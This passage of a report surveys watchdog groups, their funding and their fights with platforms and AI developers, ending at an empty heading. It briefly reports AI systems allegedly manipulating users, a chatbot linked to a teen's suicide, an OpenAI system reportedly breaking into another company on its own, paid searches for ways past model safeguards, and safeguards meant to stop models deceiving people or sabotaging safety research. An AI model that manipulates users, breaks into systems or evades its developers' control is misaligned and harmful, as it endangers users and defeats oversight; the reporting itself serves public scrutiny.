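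Media Matters spent about $15 million on lawyers in 20 months, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). That includes the cost of resisting the government investigations. The group laid off about a dozen people in May 2024, and its president, Angelo Carusone, mentioned the "legal assault on multiple fronts" when announcing the cuts, TheWrap reported. It also lost major donors and considered closing. Settlement talks failed after Musk's side demanded a full retraction, the group's assets and its dissolution, according to The Advocate.

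X had also sued Media Matters through subsidiaries in Ireland and Singapore. A federal judge in California blocked those suits at Media Matters' request, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because the group had waited too long to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

X's choice of court explains much of the difference between the two cases, but probably not all of it. X claimed that the Media Matters article was false, and a judge can't easily reject such a claim without looking at the evidence.

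### State and federal investigations

Media Matters had more success against governments. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations after Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, urged state prosecutors to look into the group. Federal judges in Washington blocked both investigations as probable retaliation for its journalism.

In May 2025 the FTC followed with a demand for Media Matters' budgets, its studies of advertising on social media, and the data and code behind them, according to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington. Under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC was investigating whether advertisers had organised boycotts of platforms for political reasons. It also demanded all the group's communications with anyone about labelling content as hate speech or misinformation. Handing these over would make it hard for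 a watchdog to promise sources confidentiality in future.

In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, calling it "a straightforward First Amendment violation". The appeals court left the block in place by two votes to one, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, a week after a further hearing, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The First Amendment restrains governments but not companies, so Media Matters could use it to stop the investigations, but it was much less useful against X.

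### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory began studying the abuse of social media in 2019. Before the 2020 election it joined the University of Washington and others in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false rumours about voting. The partnership sometimes reported posts to the platforms and recommended what to do about them. A second project, on Covid vaccines, worked similarly.

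Republicans in Congress and conservative activists said this was censorship. They argued that government officials, who could not lawfully suppress opinions themselves, got universities to ask the platforms to do it. The critics had some evidence. The election project had worked with a federal cybersecurity agency and accepted reports from the Democratic National Committee. In one email to Twitter, the vaccine project had listed true accounts of side effects among the kinds of posts that could discourage vaccination. The researchers answered that they had only made recommendations, that the platforms made their own decisions, and that telling a company about a post is itself free speech.

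Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded documents from Stanford. According to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, the demands covered students, and the committee published some of their names. Conservative groups filed three lawsuits, and Stanford spent millions of dollars defending itself. The founding director of the Stanford Internet Observatory left in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford let the contract of the observatory's research director, Renée DiResta, expire and told others on the eight-person team to look for work elsewhere. The observatory would do no more research on elections.

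Jackson (2024) recounts in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* that Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!" Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory, and its child-safety work and academic journal did continue. The university also said that the observatory's founding grants would soon run out. But the election research, which had attracted the lawsuits and subpoenas, did end, and political pressure was probably the main reason.

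The University of Washington's team had run the same project, and Congress had questioned it too, but the team kept working and studied the 2024 election. Its best-known researcher, Kate Starbird, had tenure, while DiResta's job depended on a contract that Stanford could let lapse.

The courts eventually sided with the researchers in *Hines v. Stamos*, which Miller's organisation, America First Legal, filed in 2023. The activist Jill Hines claimed that the partnership had got Facebook to restrict her posts about Covid. The Democratic committee had sent the partnership one of her posts, in a batch of more than 200 web pages. But the partnership's records marked her Covid posts as outside its work on elections, and nobody found any message to Facebook about her. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026, and an appeals court agreed in November. DiResta (2026), in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat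 Stephen Miller in court*, quotes the appeals court's finding that the platforms took no detectable action on most of the partnership's recommendations.

DiResta calls the censorship theory a fantasy, but the judges ruled only that Hines couldn't connect her injury to Stanford. They did not rule that a university should pass a political party's complaints to a social network. The lawsuits had already disrupted the research. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) notes that many of the researchers had cut back their work or changed jobs by the time the judge ruled.

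### The visa bans

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how large platforms handle illegal and harmful content. The others worked for nonprofits. Imran Ahmed ran CCDH, and Clare Melford ran the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites for advertisers. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon ran HateAid, which helps victims of online abuse in Germany. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of trying to coerce American platforms into suppressing American opinions.

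CCDH's critics pointed to its 2021 report on the "Disinformation Dozen", twelve people whom it blamed for up to 65 per cent of the anti-vaccine posts it had sampled. CCDH wanted the platforms to remove their accounts, and the White House repeated the figure while pressing Facebook to do more. Facebook objected that the twelve accounted for only about 0.05 per cent of views of vaccine-related posts on its site. The two percentages measure different things, but a reader of the report could easily have thought that twelve people were responsible for most of the anti-vaccine content Americans saw.

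The critics were right that CCDH wanted platforms to silence particular Americans. But CCDH could only ask, and had little power to force a platform to act, as X's lawsuit illustrates. HateAid has slightly more power, because the German authorities have made it a "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act. Platforms must deal with its reports first, though they still decide whether a post is illegal. HateAid rejected the accusation of censorship and said it would not be intimidated.

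Ahmed was a permanent resident of the United States, so he risked deportation but could also go to an American court. He sued, and on 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The campaigners who lived in Europe had no comparable remedy, because American courts rarely review visa refusals for people abroad.

### A right to data in Europe

The Digital Services Act gives researchers some of what AlgorithmWatch lacked in 2021. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One of the two rights of access it creates lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, ask for data already public on the platform if they are studying risks to society such as threats to elections. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.

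Researchers can also apply for data that the company keeps private, such as records of what its software recommended to users. They must belong to a research organisation, and a national regulator must approve the project. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it can't simply refuse. Applications didn't open until 29 October 2025, after the European Commission settled the detailed rules.

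The Commission took longer to enforce the right to public data than researchers had hoped. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024, partly over the closure of CrowdTangle just before the European elections. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that both Meta and TikTok made access too difficult. That December, 18 days before the visa bans, it fined X €120 million in the first fine under the act, partly because X had obstructed researchers and its terms forbade them to collect public data automatically.

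Article 40 would not have protected Media Matters or the Stanford researchers, because it has no provision on who pays for lawyers. It also applies only to platforms and search engines, not to AI models as such.

### A safe harbour for testing AI

Independent testers of AI models have a similar problem with terms of service. To find out whether a model will help with a crime or reproduce copyrighted pictures, a tester usually has to ask it to, and the developer's terms often forbid that. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills.

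In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 350 researchers and others supported the idea in an open letter. They asked developers to promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and responsibly report what they find, and not to suspend those people's accounts. Because a developer can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their questions, the proposal would let an outside body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance. Without that arrangement, the developer would at least have to explain a suspension and consider an appeal.

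Companies accepted parts of this proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI broadened its existing promise to security researchers to cover some academic work on model safety. Some companies preferred to pay for reports of faults. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited testers who found a way past its safeguards. OpenAI ran a similar programme in 2025 for people trying to get dangerous biological information out of ChatGPT, and made them sign a non-disclosure agreement covering what they found.

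## How the organisations are funded and which ran out of money

Media Matters spent about $15 million on lawyers in 20 months while it fought X and several government investigations. At that rate, EPIC's savings would have lasted under six months, CDT's less than two years, and EFF's about six years.

These estimates are rough. "Savings" means net assets (what a group owns minus what it owes), and some of that is buildings or grants that donors have earmarked for particular projects. EFF and EPIC also employ their own lawyers, so the same legal fight would probably cost them less.

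American nonprofits have to publish their tax returns, and ProPublica puts the main figures online. The table uses ProPublica's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc*, *Center For Democracy And Technology* and *Electronic Privacy Information Center*, which start in 2011, and the latest return from EFF (2026). The last three columns show how many months each group could have kept spending with no income.

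| Organisation | Income, 2011 | Income, latest year | Savings, latest year | Months covered, 2011 | Months covered, 2016 | Months covered, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | $5.5m | $21.6m | $56.1m | 24 | 33 | 26 |
| CDT | $5.0m | $11.3m | $16.0m | 14 | 3 | 22 |
| EPIC | $1.2m | $3.0m | $4.2m | 22 | 19 | 15 |

The latest year is 2024 for CDT and EPIC, and the year to June 2025 for EFF, which employed 121 people in 2024.

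EPIC spent only $1.1 million in 2011, the year the FTC announced its settlements with Google and Facebook. Complaining to a regulator is cheap, which is much of its appeal to a small group.

Of the three, CDT came closest to running out of money. It lost money every year from 2013 to 2016, about $3 million in all, because it kept spending roughly $5 million a year while its income averaged $4.3 million. These losses used up two-thirds of its savings. EPIC would have lost about half a million dollars in 2021 if it had not made $1.3 million by selling assets.

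### Do members make a group last?

Many people in this field believe that groups last if their members fund them. That seems to fit noyb, which gets about a third of its income from members' fees, and EFF, which tells supporters that it relies on "people like you".

The *Annual Report* of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) breaks down its income of $33.2 million for the year to June 2024. Gifts under $1,000, which the auditors record as memberships, came to $4.0 million, or 12 per cent, enough to pay for about ten weeks of EFF's work. Bequests brought in $11.7 million. According to EFF's *Financial Statements* (2025), a single bequest supplied 29 per cent of revenue that year, and another had supplied 23 per cent the year before.

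Individuals, including those who gave through their own foundations, supplied about 61 per cent of EFF's income. Companies gave less than 3 per cent, compared with nearly two-fifths in 1993. EFF is therefore right that individuals pay for its work, but in the year these accounts cover, bequests from a few people brought in much more than its 30,000 members gave. Some of those people may well have begun as members making small annual gifts, but the accounts can't show how many.

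Electronic Frontiers Australia, a separate group founded in 1994, depends on its members more than either EFF or noyb does. Subscriptions made up 40 per cent of its income in the year to June 2025. But that income was only 8,674 Australian dollars, according to its *Profit and Loss* (2025). A group can survive for decades on that little if volunteers do the work, but it can't pay a lawyer or an engineer.

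Other groups have lasted with hardly any money from members. CDT, which is as old as EPIC, gets 3 per cent of its income from individuals and 56 per cent from foundations. Privacy International has survived mainly on grants for 36 years, and Citizen Lab for 25. Several younger groups also rely mostly on grants, including AlgorithmWatch, the AI Now Institute in New York (which studies the effects of AI on society) and Access Now (which helps activists under digital attack). CPSR, by contrast, closed despite having had 3,100 members at its peak.

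It may matter more whether a group can spend its money freely. Donors had placed no restrictions on $51.1 million of the $57.1 million that EFF held in June 2024, so EFF could spend that money on an unexpected lawsuit without their permission. A foundation can offer the same freedom. Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* records two grants to CDT for general support, $750,000 over three years from 2023 and $1.2 million over slightly more than three years from 2025. But a foundation can end its support with one decision, while members usually leave gradually. EFF had 34,500 members in 2022.

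The Snowden disclosures of June 2013 give a rough test of how much individual donors matter. All three American groups worked on government surveillance, so each had a chance to raise money from the scandal. EFF's income rose 44 per cent in the following year, and EPIC's doubled between 2013 and 2014. CDT, which had few individual donors, took in only 8 per cent more in 2014 than in 2012 and lost money throughout. This is consistent with individuals responding quickly to the news while companies and foundations don't. But one large bequest or court award could have produced either EFF's or EPIC's increase, and the published summaries don't list such income separately.

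This is weak evidence about what makes a group last, because there are perhaps a dozen organisations to compare and nearly all of them survived. Funding may also be a result of success rather than its cause, since a group that wins well-known cases attracts members and bequests. Chance matters too. EFF got through the late 1990s because one founder covered its costs, and it built up its large savings only later.

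### Money from settlements

Cy pres awards are an unpredictable source of income. EFF received $0.5 million from them in the year to June 2023 and $6.1 million the next year, of which $5.7 million came from one settlement with the bank Wells Fargo. The following year, the line of its tax return that had held this money fell from $6.0 million to $0.7 million. Staff costs rose by a fifth that year, when EFF signed a contract with its employees' union, and it spent $4.2 million more than it took in. EFF could afford this because it had two years of spending saved, but a smaller group that had hired people because of a similar award would have had to dismiss them.

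The other defendants that year included a health insurer and a restaurant chain. EFF rarely criticises such companies, so the awards gave it little reason to hold back. The conflict of interest is more serious when the money comes from a company that the recipients are supposed to watch.

The lawyers on both sides of the Google Buzz settlement drew up a list of nonprofits to receive most of the $8.5 million. They left out EPIC, although it had brought the complaint to the FTC. EPIC objected, pointing out that some of the chosen groups already received money from Google. In 2011 the judge added EPIC to the list and gave it $500,000, nearly half of what it spent that year. EFF was to get $1 million and CDT $500,000.

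EPIC sued to have the Buzz order enforced less than a year after the award, so the money doesn't seem to have softened its view of Google. It is harder to know whether the prospect of an award stops groups from objecting to settlements. A judge deciding whether to approve a settlement needs to hear from people who think it too weak, and privacy groups are well placed to say so, but a group that hopes for a share has a reason to stay quiet. EPIC did object to a later settlement in which Google paid another $8.5 million for passing people's search terms to the websites they visited, partly because Google could carry on as before. CDT and EFF defended cy pres awards when that case reached the Supreme Court, which sent it back in 2019 without deciding whether such awards were proper. EPIC has continued to accept awards from other cases, including the one over Google's location tracking.

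Stanford's Center for Internet and Society tried to keep its funding sources separate. Jonathan Mayer was working there when he exposed Google's tracking of Safari users. The centre later said in a court filing that Google's regular gifts were not to be used for its work on privacy. This protected the privacy researchers from Google's influence, but they had to find other donors while their colleagues could use Google's money.

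### CDT's company donors

According to CDT's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), companies gave 39 per cent of its income in 2020. Another 11 per cent came from Tech Prom, its annual party for people who work on technology policy. The party's main sponsors included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

By 2024 the companies' share had fallen to 24 per cent, with 10 per cent from events, according to CDT's *Financials*. Their share fell because foundations doubled their giving, from about $2.8 million in 2020 to $5.8 million in 2024, while the companies' giving rose only slightly, from about $2.3 million to $2.5 million.

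Google and Meta each gave CDT at least $500,000 in 2024, together at least about a tenth of its income. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000. CDT, which runs a programme on AI governance, also received at least $50,000 from OpenAI and at least $10,000 from Anthropic, both AI developers. In 2020 its board included executives from Microsoft and Mozilla, and its advisory council had members from Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

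CDT says its donors have "no influence or control" over its projects or priorities. It publishes their names, grouped by the size of the gift. It has also opposed donors' interests at times. In 2020, for example, it called for a halt to the federal government's use of face recognition, although Amazon, which sold the technology, had given it at least $100,000 that year.

CDT would argue that working with companies gets results. It and several civil rights groups spent almost two years helping Airbnb design a way to measure racial discrimination on its site. Airbnb would probably have been less willing to let a hostile group so close to its data. But Airbnb was also a donor, and measuring discrimination is only a first step towards reducing it.

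On other issues, CDT and its donors wanted the same thing. In June 2020, CDT sued over an order by President Trump that threatened social networks' legal protection for what their users post. Facebook and Twitter, both donors, stood to benefit, but CDT had good free-speech reasons to sue and may well have done so without their money.

Donor influence is hardest to detect when it keeps an organisation from starting a campaign. EFF spent nearly five years pressing Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, to stop helping the police ask customers for video, and in 2024 Ring shut down the tool police used to make those requests. Ring had given CDT at least $50,000 in 2020. The donation doesn't show that CDT went easy on Ring. A fair test would compare what CDT published about its donors with what it published about similar companies that gave it nothing.

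### New America and Google

A dispute at New America, the think tank that then housed Ranking Digital Rights, exposed pressure from a donor. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired the think tank's board until 2016. New America's Open Markets programme, directed by Barry Lynn, argued that a few big companies had too much power.

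On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a short statement on New America's website praising the fine and urging American regulators to do the same. According to the *New York Times*, which reported the story that August, Schmidt let New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, know he was unhappy. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave.

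Slaughter denied that Google had anything to do with the decision. She said Lynn had repeatedly broken New America's standards of openness and collegiality, and that she had spent two months trying to find a way for his team to stay. Google said it had not asked for anyone's removal and that it supported many groups that disagreed with it. Ranking Digital Rights stayed at New America until 2024 and kept publishing Google's scores, so the think tank did not drive out every critic of the company.

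But Slaughter had written to Lynn about an earlier Open Markets event in 2016, when New America hoped to expand its relationship with Google, and asked him to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others". Whatever the final reason for the break, the email is strong evidence that Google's money influenced how she managed a critic, which could have happened without Google asking for anything.

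The email also shows how the pressure reached a team that didn't depend on Google's money. Lynn's criticism put his colleagues' budgets at risk, which the president was also responsible for. A watchdog inside a larger institution therefore has to worry about the institution's donors as well as its own. Lynn's team of about ten set up independently as the Open Markets Institute and continued to criticise Google.

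### When the money stops

Few of these organisations have closed for lack of money. Those in financial trouble more often cut a programme or become part of a larger organisation.

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, started with $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, and began publishing in 2020. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California, took it over in April 2024. The Markup's reporters still investigate technology. Newmark's gift was large enough to build a first-rate newsroom quickly, but investigative reporting earns very little, and The Markup would have needed other gifts of similar size to stay independent.

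In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the maker of Firefox, cut 30 per cent of its staff and closed its advocacy division, which had campaigned against other technology companies. Most of Mozilla's money comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Three months before the cuts, a federal judge had ruled that Google used payments of this kind to protect an illegal monopoly. Google was still paying, however, and the foundation's head, Nabiha Syed, who had previously run The Markup, attributed the cuts to a need for focus. The cuts are therefore poor evidence of what happens when a donor leaves, but they show that advocacy was easier for Mozilla to give up than its other work.

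American government money stopped suddenly in 2025. The Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit financed by Congress, pays for software that gets round censorship and surveillance, and has supported the Tor network and Let's Encrypt. CDT credited the fund and its projects with helping more than two billion people in over 60 countries to use the internet safely. In 2020 CDT joined more than 500 organisations in defending the fund against new managers at its parent agency. By 2024 the fund was also a CDT donor, giving at least $100,000.

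In March 2025 President Trump ordered drastic cuts at the parent agency, which then cancelled the fund's grant. The fund sued, and the agency reversed the cancellation within weeks. Groups abroad that had relied on American foreign aid for digital security work had less chance of getting their money back, because most couldn't easily sue in an American court. Few had savings or rich supporters at home.

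EFF refuses government money, so the federal funding cuts didn't directly affect its budget. It could also sue the government without putting a federal grant at risk. In February 2025 it sued the federal personnel office for giving Elon Musk's cost-cutting team access to government workers' records, according to EFF's *2025 Annual Report*.

EFF may also have lost some foundation support. It thanked fourteen foundations in its report for 2022, six in 2024 and four in 2025, though it may not have compiled the lists by the same rules. Foundation grants are such a small part of EFF's income that it could lose most of them and carry on. CDT gets more than half its income from foundations, so losing that money would be a disaster.

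### New money for work on AI

In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people's interests. The planned $100 million a year is almost three times the latest combined income of EFF, CDT and EPIC. Watchdogs will get only part of it, because the coalition also covers education, jobs and the arts. Some of the money may also replace grants the foundations would have made anyway.

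Ford, MacArthur, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment, all members of the Humanity AI coalition, were already funding CDT in 2024. The Mozilla Foundation joined the coalition less than a year after closing its own advocacy division. Because the donors overlap, a watchdog that adds a Humanity AI grant to its existing ones may have more money without having more independent sources of it. If these foundations lose interest in AI at the same time, several groups will run short of money.

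## 2018 to 2026: pressure groups aimed at AI developers

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a small research nonprofit, published a charter that put its duty to humanity first. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Other developers later made their own promises, such as to pause if their models became too dangerous.

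Most nonprofits that pressure AI developers can't see the companies' unreleased models or internal records, but they can compare what the companies have publicly promised with what they do, much as EPIC did with privacy policies.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn a capped return, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors weigh a stated social purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

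American charities answer to state attorneys general, who can go to court if a charity's directors neglect its purpose. This gave real power over the plan to two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. The plan's opponents concentrated on them.

In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to both attorneys general (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 2025). They asked the officials to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control (Not For Private Gain, *An Open Letter*, 2025). They argued that under the new plan only shareholders could sue over how the company balanced profit against its purpose, and that shareholders would want more profit. That month over 50 California organisations also petitioned Bonta to halt the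 conversion (San Francisco Foundation, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*).

On 5 May, less than three weeks after the letter, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025).

This is strong evidence that the attorneys general changed the plan, and moderate evidence that the campaign did. The signatories made a specific demand and OpenAI met it quickly, but "civic leaders" could mean the petitioners or people OpenAI had chosen to consult. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, the Delaware Department of Justice (2025) credited the "engagement and prompting" of the two attorneys general and mentioned no nonprofit. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letter. Fortune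 (2025) noted that OpenAI was also facing criticism from competitors and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders.

The attorneys general negotiated for another five months and then agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before. The table shows the main points.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
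|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes | No | It appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Nonprofit would govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

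The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets a safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in who controls the company. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at OpenAI's expense.

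The campaigners called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. They worried that nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. They also disliked the extra shares, which give the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed to caution. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. (Its board did dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but Altman was back within five days.)

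The California coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, got less of what it wanted. After the May announcement, it still asked for OpenAI's charitable assets to go to an independent trust, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, but the attorneys general did not require that. In 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, alleging "self-dealing" by OpenAI's leaders, Russell reported in *The Sacramento Bee*.

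### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics, including Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. OpenAI was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit at the time, and it demanded information about the groups' funders, especially any link to Musk. It also demanded their private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for all of the group's communications with journalists.

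The groups called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk, at least for Encode. It is much less convincing for the questions about SB 53, which had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had wronged Musk. A small group also has to spend money and time answering a subpoena, whatever the motive behind it. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that a court had rejected Musk's claims by June 2026.

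### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has graded AI companies since November 2024. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as whistleblower protection, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

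| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not rated | F |

One company's grade rose and four fell, but the experts choose their own weights and may have become stricter, so the lower grades don't prove worse behaviour. The companies' documents are better evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached a danger threshold, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

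Five companies published new or fuller safety plans as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so there is little reason to credit the index for the change.

EFF's stars had more effect, probably because companies knew exactly how to earn them and could do so easily. The institute asks for much harder changes, and a company can't work out in advance how seven experts will weigh them. But the index has two advantages over earlier ratings. It comes out about every seven months, so companies are reminded of it often, and it ends with specific recommendations. One is that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers. If OpenAI does this before the next edition, the institute will have its first moderate evidence of influence.

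The grades are also a weak guide to how safe any one product is. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the grades do not certify how individual models perform in use.

### The Midas Project and SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some voluntary promises enforceable. It requires large AI developers in California to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes (incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and to follow it. It also forbids them from misleading the public about whether they are complying.

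Within weeks, The Midas Project made what may have been the first public accusation under the law. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's plan required special safeguards to stop such models deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

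OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

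A company that writes an ambiguous safety plan shouldn't be the only judge of what it means. But the accusation did not produce a documented change. OpenAI had published its clarification with the model, so The Midas Project can't take credit for it. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. A watchdog in California is therefore in the same position as EPIC was with the FTC. SB 53 also lets developers escape a commitment by changing their plans, as companies can with privacy policies. Johnston called the law's requirements a low floor because a company chooses its own plan, can revise it, and only has to follow it and not lie about it.

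### Lawsuits over chatbots and children

Families have had more success in court, because they can show that a product harmed a particular person. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to one of the chatbots. The Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a private firm, represented Garcia. More families sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote, but the judge was not prepared to accept that so early in the case.

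On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that within a month it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

The limit on minors is one of the largest documented changes any group has helped to win from an AI company, because it shut a whole class of customers out of the main product. There is moderate evidence that the lawsuits contributed. Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, and many of those reports were about the lawsuits. But two senators had also proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before the company's announcement.

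The same two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that the company had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that the model was manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They have since sued OpenAI on behalf of a man who survived a suicide attempt, in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

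### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) from developing or releasing new AI models. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid business practices that break other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and releasing systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

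The plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. They also cite recent incidents, such as one in July when an OpenAI system broke into another AI company by itself. They wrote in the complaint that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (quoted in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

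The four groups must first show that they may sue at all. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that a nonprofit can meet this test if an unlawful practice forces it to divert staff and money from its other work. This is probably why the groups say they had to put off planned projects to deal with AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Even if the judge accepts this claim, most of the harm they fear hasn't happened yet. Lawyers were already doubtful about such cases that September (Law360, *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*).

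Another plaintiff has sued with the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

States can sue without proving a loss of their own. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing suggests that Florida's request influenced the pause, but OpenAI also had good reason to stop after the July break-in.

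### Work on policy

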